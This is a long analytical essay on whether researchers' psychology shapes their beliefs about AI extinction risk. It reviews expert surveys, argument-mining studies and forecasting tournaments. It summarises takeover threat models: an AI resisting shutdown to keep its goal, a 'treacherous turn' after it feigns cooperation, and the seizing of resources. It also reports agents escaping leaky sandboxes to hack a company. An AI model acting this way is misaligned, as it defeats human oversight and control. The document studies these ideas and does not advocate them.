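# Do the psychology and culture of researchers shape their beliefs about AI risk?

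## The threat models and the question about the people who hold them

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could take control of the future from humans, and about how likely that is. Many sum up their view as P(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of extinction within a century at 99.9%, according to International Business Times UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the neural network research behind today's systems, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns'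 about human extinction* (2026).

The gap is wider than it looks in percentages. By Bayes' rule, a person should multiply their starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Someone who began at 1% would need evidence with a ratio of about 100,000 to reach 99.9%. Most of the relevant evidence is public, so a difference in what the two men have seen probably cannot explain a gap that large, but a difference in their starting assumptions or in how they interpret the evidence could.

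Other well-known figures fall in between. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, as giving a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as giving a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. They are answering different questions, with different time limits, and "doom" can include a terrorist with an AI-designed virus as well as a machine that escapes control.

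Each side also tries to explain the other's views. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good, from which much early work on AI risk came. He said its adherents inside AI companies suffer from "paranoia", and he called Amodei "deluded". People who rate the risk high have also suggested why others rate it low. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's book *Superintelligence*, imagined a future in which warnings fail partly because large industries have vested interests and prestigious scientists have built their careers on the technology.

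### Three claims about advanced AI

A threat model is an account of how AI could cause a given harm, including who or what acts, by what steps and under what conditions. The threat models where AI escapes human control depend mainly on three claims.

Instrumental convergence is a claim that goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he asked the audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so shutdown is a terrible outcome by its own measure, and it would act to prevent it. It would also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. The paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom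 (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the idea. He argued that certain means would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The means he named were self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. Critics reply that the argument projects human ambition onto machines.

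AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over the future against human wishes. The best-known version of the idea is in Bostrom's 2014 book. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts directly on its own goals once nobody can stop it. He calls this degree of strength a decisive strategic advantage. A participant in KatjaGrace's online reading group defined the term as "technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination" (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014). *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) lays out the book's central argument premise by premise. The conclusion is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome if machine intelligence ever improves explosively. One premise is that the resulting system could take control of any resource on Earth, including humans.

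A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. Bostrom (2005) wrote in *What is a Singleton?* that it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. An AI could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a moral code that everyone enforces. Bostrom thought singletons could be good or bad, and that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form one eventually.

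Together, the claims describe how an AI could take over permanently. Instrumental convergence gives it a reason to seek power, a decisive strategic advantage lets it succeed, and the resulting singleton makes the loss permanent. But a person can accept any of these claims without the others. The chess robot's reasoning could be sound for a machine far too weak to act on it. Many AI systems could displace humans without one of them becoming dominant, and a world republic would be a singleton without an AI takeover.

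Whether powerful AI leads to a single dominant AI depends heavily on how fast it improves, a point on which a concerned researcher and a sceptical one agree. Paul Christiano, who now expects humans to lose control of superintelligence unless alignment methods improve, wrote in the discussion under KatjaGrace's post that very fast gains could give one project a decisive advantage, but that he otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. LeCun told an audience in Seoul that progress is gradual and spread over many fields, so no AI could suddenly appear and rule humanity, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news article. His argument is about technology, and its validity doesn't depend on what he says about effective altruists.

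### What a disposition is, and how it could shape a belief

A disposition is a lasting feature of a person that could sway their judgement independently of the evidence. Some dispositions are personality traits, such as a tendency to worry. Others are worldviews, which are sets of broad background assumptions about, say, how fast the world changes or how far anyone can trust an abstract argument. People also absorb norms from their community, including whose opinion counts and what needs proof, and they have interests in money, status and remaining the person they have publicly claimed to be. Having read more than a colleague is not in itself a disposition, because it gives a researcher more evidence, though a disposition may have led her to read more.

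Disposition can affect who enters the field. If the people who take jobs in AI safety are those who find arguments about the far future gripping, safety researchers will be more concerned about AI risk than other researchers, even if nobody changes their mind after joining. The same sorting could fill engineering teams with people who like building things and distrust speculation.

Disposition could also affect how people interpret evidence that everyone has. In July 2026 agents built by OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, "were leaky and horribly designed". Someone who thinks of AI systems as agents could see the same event as an early case of a machine getting round its limits. The threat models leave a lot of room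 for such differences in interpretation. If Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, a dangerous AI and a safe one may behave alike while they are weak. Good behaviour then has a likelihood ratio close to one, so people who observe it keep roughly the opinion they already had.

The group can also shape a researcher's beliefs. A newcomer hears some arguments every week and others never, learns which colleagues to trust, and picks up a way of talking. Axios describes AI researchers as speaking "a probabilistic dialect" in which a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and a newcomer could easily learn to say "10%" before working out a figure. Learning a belief from a group doesn't make it wrong, since biology students mostly learn evolution from their teachers.

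Finally, researchers may hold a belief because they want it to be true or stand to gain from it. When Hubinger gave his estimate in September 2026, Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios notes that some people took his post for "fear marketing". LeCun, however, calls such warnings from the heads of AI companies "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The two accounts disagree about whether the warnings serve the companies' interests. Explaining a belief by someone's interests is weak unless the explanation specifies in advance which belief those interests should produce. It could also apply to LeCun, who heads his own AI company, AMI Labs, and argued in Seoul against slowing development down.

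All four paths run from the person to the belief, but a belief can also change the person or the company they keep. Jacob Tsimerman announced straight after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. According to Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, he did so because he saw little future for the research he enjoyed and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. He then founded an institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Someone who surveyed the institute a year from now would find Tsimerman and his colleagues worried, but couldn't tell from the survey that his worry came before he joined them. Gowers, by contrast, had mainly worried about climate change, his "anxiety of choice". He agreed to join the institute's advisory panel without sharing Tsimerman's level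 of concern, and only then decided to think the matter through.

The reverse path, from beliefs to psychology, also complicates talk about personality. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and at three leading AI companies had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could do serious harm. LeCun mentions "mental issues" among effective altruists in AI companies alongside their "paranoia". In the newspaper's account, the distress followed from the fear. An anxiety questionnaire given to these people now would pick up some of that distress, which a careless analyst would mistake for temperament.

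### Telling the paths apart

The paths differ mainly in the order of events. If dispositions decide who enters the field, future safety researchers already differ from their classmates as students, and testing this would require measuring both groups before they choose a career. If the community passes the belief on, newcomers' estimates should drift towards those of their colleagues after they arrive. Such a drift would be most convincing where people are assigned to teams almost at random. To test whether dispositions affect how people interpret evidence, an experimenter could give the same material to people with different measured dispositions and check whether they draw different conclusions. Testing the influence of interests requires a case where the stake changes and the evidence does not, such as a researcher selling her shares. It also requires anonymous answers, since people may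 say in public what they do not think. If the belief instead leads to a new job, friends or mood, it has to appear before they do.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Of these experts, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Those who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

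Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the safety literature, more than from rejecting its premises. That could be right, but worried people may also seek out the literature, or a taste for abstract argument may lead people both to read it and to believe it. A community might teach the terms and the worry together, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship. There were at most about ten of these researchers, and they were far more familiar with the terms than the other respondents and far less inclined to call the risks overstated (1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement, against 3.27 for academics), so they may account for much of the correlation between familiarity and concern. Only about one in ten of the experts who got the survey answered it, and those who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to respond.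 The argument may also be a good one, and people who know it may be more concerned because they have understood it.

Field also ran a small experiment that partly avoids this problem. The survey software randomly gave each participant one of four readings: a summary of the safety case by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay on technological danger by Bill Joy, a near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news story that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Participants' earlier interests therefore could not determine what they read. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to establish an effect. Field interprets this as a sign of settled worldviews, but only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Nobody followed up with the participants months later, and a few minutes of reading is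 a poor test of how years among colleagues might shape beliefs.

### Influence and doubt

Psychology and sociology can study whether researchers' dispositions influence their beliefs about AI risk. Even if better data showed that they do, whether that influence gives anyone a reason to doubt the beliefs would be a separate question, about what counts as a good reason. Suppose an anxious man gets up at night to check the stove and finds the gas on. His anxiety explains why he looked, but it is no reason to doubt that the gas is on. If he smells gas in every house he enters, his sense of smell is no longer much evidence of a leak, though there may still be one. Philosophers would say that he then has an undercutting reason, one that removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

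People can easily mistake strong feeling on either side for a reason of this kind. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls audience members who stood up red in the face to object to the chess robot argument, and remarks that his nine-year-old nephew follows it without trouble. Their anger and his nephew's understanding are not evidence about whether a chess robot would have reason to avoid being switched off.

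Facts about a person sometimes bear on how far to believe them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that humanity might not survive the next few years. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed that prospect, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he defended Coxon against people who had spread falsehoods about his time at Anthropic and called him a political operative without real evidence. Marcus held that about three years inside the two companies made Coxon a good witness to what his colleagues believed, but not an authority on whether they were right.

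## Where experts disagree: facts, forecasts, mechanisms or values

Coxon is a single witness, but other researchers have surveyed thousands of people in the field, and the best-known results look contradictory. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In another, about 3% named existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, as their greatest worry. Anyone who wants to explain these beliefs by psychology first has to know what they are and how much of the difference between people is real.

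### Two large surveys

The higher numbers come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led since 2016. In October 2023 her team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals, about 20,000 people. About 15% took part, or 2,778 people, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports their answers. Grace ran another wave in 2024, but the 2023 results are still the usual point of comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) put the same question to 241 language models and used the 2023 results as its human benchmark.

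Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The broadest was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who got it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Another group got the same question with a limit of 100 years, and their median was also 5%. The remaining group estimated the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause such an outcome, and their median was 10%.

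That last result can't be right, because extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction through AI advances and can't be more likely than the whole category. Since the groups were random, the wording probably raised the answers, perhaps by bringing a particular scenario to mind.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that respondents' median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Grace considers the two ideas similar. If a change of wording can move a forecast by 69 years, some of the spread between researchers is noise and doesn't need to be explained by personality. But noise can hardly explain the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy, who have both argued for their positions at length.

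The 3% figure comes from a University College London (UCL) survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between 2020 and early 2024, including scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. In June and July 2024, 7.6% of them started the survey, and the final analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%.

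Both results can be true, because researchers estimated a probability for one question and ranked their concerns for the other. Suppose 40 out of 100 researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. If 37 of these 40 worry more about something they consider nearly certain, such as fake news or job losses, only three will name extinction when they can name just one concern. The UCL categories were also narrow, so even the top one drew only about a tenth of the answers. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together, these four categories account for at most 10.4% of the answers, about as much as malicious use.

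O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. A ranking of concerns doesn't support that conclusion, since someone who names misinformation may still put extinction at 10%. For the same reason, the AI Impacts numbers don't show that researchers think much about extinction. Many researchers seem to expect both great good and great harm. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

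Researchers' fears also haven't followed their timelines closely. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that their combined forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. A year later the forecast was 2047. Yet the median chance they gave of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. If researchers feared AI mainly because they expected it soon, their fear should have grown in 2023. The comparison is rough, because the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, which can hide small changes. Still, it suggests that researchers' fears depend more on what they expect powerful AI to do than on when they expect it. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found the same pattern in economics. Experts disagreed about AI's economic effects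 mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and less because they disagreed about the pace of progress.

What researchers want done about AI is a separate question. In the UCL survey, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour, according to Tech Brew (2025). In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The two results don't establish a trend, because opposing top speed is a much weaker position than wanting a slowdown. A researcher could also want a slowdown because of unemployment or cyberattacks, without expecting AI to take over.

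*Pacing the Frontier*, a petition from July 2026, asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its 1,171 signatories were all employees of frontier AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. So some of the people building the technology want at least the option of slowing it down, though the signatures don't show what share of their colleagues agree.

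### Region, gender and workplace

If people's backgrounds shape their views of AI, groups with different backgrounds should give different answers. The largest known gap is between regions. In the 2016 survey wave, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within about 30 years, while those from North American universities expected it to take 74 years. Seniority and citation counts didn't predict the answers.

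The gap persisted in 2023, at least in direction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the survey, respondents who had studied in Asia again expected such machines earlier, and they also gave a higher median chance of extinction or disempowerment. This correlation is more informative than most in the field, because people choose an undergraduate university before they start a career in AI, so their opinions about AI risk are unlikely to have determined the choice. But researchers who studied in Asia may differ from their North American colleagues in many ways, including their attitude to technology, the problems they work on, what they read, or just how they use a probability scale.

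Women were about two thirds as likely as the average invitee to take part in the 2023 survey, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Only about one in ten invitees were women, so their lower response rate hardly affected the totals. In the UCL survey, 8% of women named bias in AI systems as their main worry, compared with 4% of men.

Researchers' views differed less by workplace than one might expect. Those at companies were more likely than those at universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI, and more of them named hype as their main concern (7% against 4%). In the AI Impacts survey, however, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was at least 5% among researchers in both industry and academia.

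Beliefs about the technology divided the UCL respondents more sharply. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most tasks, is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry and 2% named hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1% and 10%. But those who considered AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The same forecast seems to make some researchers afraid and others impatient, so it doesn't by itself determine which side they take.

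### Did the surveyors' own community shape the answers?

Critics suspect that AI Impacts found so much concern because it belongs to a concerned community. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* tied the survey to effective altruism and cited critics who think that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey. They add that asking experts for probabilities hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. AI Impacts does have ties to this community, since Grace also led the online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Worried people might have been more eager to take part, and the questions might have suggested extinction to people who had never considered it.

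Grace has a good answer to doubts about who took part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and the team paid respondents, often $50, so that people without a special interest would also reply. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few unconcerned respondents could have quit when the questions turned to extinction. In 2022 she sent invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a well-known AI safety organisation, and saw no systematic difference in response rates.

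Her best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought "little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have responded out of fear of AI, and their median was also 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents said the subject particularly interested them, so AI safety researchers made up roughly a tenth of respondents at most.

A public event on AI risk at Harvard shows how much an audience's interest can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the audience's answers to a slightly modified version of Grace's question, collected before the talks began. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers, and the median was between 40% and 60%. Part of the difference may come from the modified question or from two more years of AI progress, but people who spend an evening at an event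 on AI risk are clearly not a representative sample. If AI Impacts had advertised its topic, it might have drawn a similar group.

Grace's reply is weaker on the survey questions themselves. If people who have barely thought about a subject give the same number as everyone else, the number may not reflect much of an opinion. "5%" could mean something like "unlikely, but who knows". Grace doubts that such respondents have a far smaller risk in mind, because they would then have entered 0% or 1%. She mentions an experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower. She considers the result extreme and says that, as far as she knows, it has appeared only once. She also concedes that it isn't clear which disasters respondents imagine, and that literal extinction may be a small part of what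 they have in mind.

The survey is therefore good evidence that some people who work on AI take extinction seriously, which is mainly what Grace uses it to show. But it is a poor measure of how likely researchers think extinction is.

The suspicion applies to the UCL team too. O'Donovan and colleagues, who work in a department of science and technology studies, describe the AI safety field as focused on "long-term, speculative risks" and present their 3% as a corrective to it. They offered no payment, and their response rate was less than a third of Grace's. Their open question avoided suggesting extinction, but respondents with several worries had to pick one. Each team asked a question that suited its view of the field and got an answer consistent with that view.

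### How optimists and pessimists contradict each other

A percentage doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Field's two clusters, AI as a tool and AI as an agent, hint at what divides researchers, but that survey gave respondents ready-made statements. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what people argue when they have hours to explain themselves. They used all but two of the first 493 episodes (April 2018 to March 2026) of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests have included many leading AI researchers and executives.

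They treated every opinion as a conclusion that rests on a chain of premises, and sorted the premises into five types. Factual premises are about how things are or were, and forecasts are about how they will be. Causal premises are claims that one thing leads to another. Evaluative premises are judgments that something is good or bad, and definitional premises are about what a word covers.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, independently summarized what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. They then extracted the conclusions and premises, including unstated premises that the arguments needed. At each step, GPT-4.1 compared the two versions with the source material and wrote the final one. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, and 76% of them depended on at least one unstated premise.

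Of these conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, with 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and the rest neutral. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. They used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions in a pair without contradiction, and found that 82% of the pairs were incompatible. They then used the models to search these pairs for the exact claims on which the two arguments clashed, and to separate root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear once the speakers had settled another disagreement.

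LeCun and Yampolskiy are a good example of how experts disagree about AI risk. LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. He argued that people will have AI assistants that block manipulative AIs as spam filters block junk mail, that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and that advances in AI spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy concluded that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. He compared it to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug while modifying itself. He added that there is no second chance with an existential risk.

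Both men treated extinction as unacceptable. In the models' analysis, their dispute came from three questions. The first is a forecast of whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and four further disagreements followed from it. The second is the causal question of whether a large population of well-behaved AIs could make a failure recoverable. The third is whether the history of countermeasures, which concerns failures that people survived, is relevant to one they might not survive.

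Researchers who never appear on podcasts also disagree about that forecast. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study with 25 researchers, found that they were split on whether AI that improves AI could set off a runaway acceleration.

Across all the pairs on existential risk, Koçak and colleagues compared how often each type of premise occurred with how often it was the root of a disagreement. If people disagreed over premises at random, the table's two percentage columns would match.

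| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | AI assistants will block manipulation by other AIs (LeCun) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will eventually modify themselves (Yampolskiy) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs (LeCun) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction is unacceptable (both) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
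| Definitional | Permanent control would be a "perpetual safety machine" (Yampolskiy) | about 5% | about 4% |

Facts were the most common kind of premise, but the two sides mostly accepted each other's facts. They disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, which together make up about two thirds of the roots of the dispute. Within a given topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims and values, though the pessimists used slightly more premises.

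Koçak and colleagues then grouped the arguments by the causal explanations behind them, and described the main division as "design versus emergence". Optimists tend to regard AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and others argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, whereas animals evolved. Pessimists tend to regard AI as a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw. Twelve speakers described a misaligned superintelligence pursuing goals in which humans have no place.

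The same axis of disagreement appears in the threat models. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because it can't pursue the goal its designer gave it once it is switched off. An optimist who replies that designed machines have no survival instinct gives a reason to think one source of the drive to survive is missing, but the robot's drive comes from its goal.

### What this means for the role of values

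Differences in values are the root of about one in nine disagreements about existential risk. Disputes about risk are often explained by people having different moral priorities and interpreting the evidence to match, but if that fully explained these disagreements, the share would probably be higher.

Koçak and colleagues may have missed some value conflicts, because speakers often leave their values unstated. They found that 42.5% of evaluative premises were unstated. Their method is meant to recover these premises, and in the debate about AI companions it classed about a third of the disagreements as evaluative. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued that talking to an AI reduces loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute that effect, but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner can replace human company. That debate contained only 65 optimistic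 and pessimistic conclusions, too few to establish that values were over-represented in it, so it is only modest evidence that the method would detect a hidden moral dispute. In an independent study, the Forecasting Research Institute had concerned and sceptical forecasters collaborate for months, and it likewise traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal models.

The low figure for values partly reflects the subject, however. Whether AI will escape human control is a question about what will happen, so people who disagree about it will naturally disagree about forecasts and causes. If Fridman had asked his guests how much economic growth they would give up to lower the risk from 5% to 4%, their values would have mattered far more. Two people could agree on every premise in the table and still disagree about whether to slow AI down, because one cares more about people not yet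 born, or about patients who need new medicines now.

The percentages also depend heavily on the models. Two doctoral students reviewed the chains from 30 guest summaries and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. But approving a finished chain is easier than arriving at the same one independently, and the models also sorted the disagreements into types. When a model supplies a missing premise, it adds whatever would make the argument coherent, which may not be what the speaker had in mind. Fridman also chose the guests, many of whom are famous for their opinions, so they may disagree in different ways from the thousands of researchers in the surveys.

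The more basic limit is that the argument someone gives for a belief may not be what led them to it. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and their results are compatible with nearly all the psychological explanations. A disposition could affect someone's view of AI risk by shaping their forecasts and causal beliefs. Researchers who trust engineers may find it obvious that designers will keep control, while those who distrust institutions may find it obvious that they won't. Someone with a financial interest in AI who defends it on a podcast would be far more likely to say that progress is gradual than that extinction is acceptable. LeCun's premise that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs could come from a careful reading of history or from a lifelong fondness for technology, and the transcript would be the same either way.

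## Worldviews: how researchers think AI and history work

LeCun's premise that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs is part of a broader worldview about how technology develops. People interpret each new piece of evidence through such assumptions, which could explain why optimists and pessimists make different forecasts while accepting mostly the same facts. Field investigated what kind of thing AI experts think AI is. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict the future, had forecasters who were concerned about AI risk debate sceptical ones for two months, then examined what they still disagreed about.

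### Tool or agent

Field based the survey's statements on interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates had presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, used the language model Claude to pick out the objections, and turned the nine most common into statements that respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

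Field then looked for pairs of answers with a correlation of at least 0.25. People who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that humans can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls this the "uncontrollable agent" view.

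These clusters are loose. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Also, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. It's reasonable to think a danger is real but exaggerated, and neither of Field's worldviews describes people who hold that view.

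The differences between professions are more informative:

| Statement (average agreement, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
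| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

In this sample, safety researchers and academics disagreed more about whether people could switch machines off (1.64 points apart) than about whether machines would try to stay in operation (0.36 points apart). Safety researchers also had much more faith in existing methods, so some of the apparent disagreement about the nature of AI may be about how far current technology will go.

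The table's group of safety researchers almost certainly consisted of only seven people, because all nine of the group's averages, including the four that the table leaves out, are multiples of one-seventh. Most of the group came from the same fellowship. Even with so few people, chance is unlikely to explain the gap on the off switch, but seven people with such similar backgrounds can't represent a whole profession.

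Field connects the two views with the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an "engineering" and a "philosophy" approach to AI safety. People who take the engineering approach start from existing systems and look at problems that are already serious, or are minor now but likely to get worse. People who take the philosophy approach think about the limiting case of very advanced systems, and are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible for any current system. Omohundro's chess robot belongs to the philosophy approach.

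Steinhardt's distinction fits the survey only in part. Industry respondents agreed most that AIs will be tools, but they trusted the off switch slightly less than academics did. One respondent objected to an assigned reading because its author extrapolated from a graph, which "anyone with a scientific brain" knows not to do. Extrapolating from a measured trend is a very empirical way to forecast, yet concerned researchers often rely on it, and this critic rejected it on principle.

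### Does scepticism come from ignorance?

Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. The correlation for "instrumental convergence" was weak (-0.23), but the survey found a larger difference for "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

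However, the experts knew more about instrumental convergence than Field's abstract suggests. Field writes that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. About 37% knew at least a little about it, and others had heard the name. People can also have an idea without knowing the technical term for it. About half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most of them hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", the argument that predicts such drives.

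The same kind of explanation could apply to the safety researchers, who knew less than the other experts about difficult machine learning concepts such as Markov random fields, a family of statistical models. A sceptic could say that safety researchers worry because they don't understand the technology, and would have about as much evidence as Field does. The correlations would also look the same if people became concerned first and then learned the vocabulary from others who shared their concern.

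If sceptics doubt the risk because they don't know the arguments, they should become more concerned once they learn them. Field's assigned readings barely changed respondents' answers, but respondents spent only a few minutes on them. FRI gave its sceptics much more time.

### Two months of argument

FRI began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, or superforecasters, who were selected for their measured accuracy on short-range questions. They deliberated in four stages, according to Hadshar, who worked with FRI on its analysis. FRI rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others, but few changed their minds about AI. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median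 superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Some readers thought the arguments hadn't had a fair hearing in the tournament. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions. FRI therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

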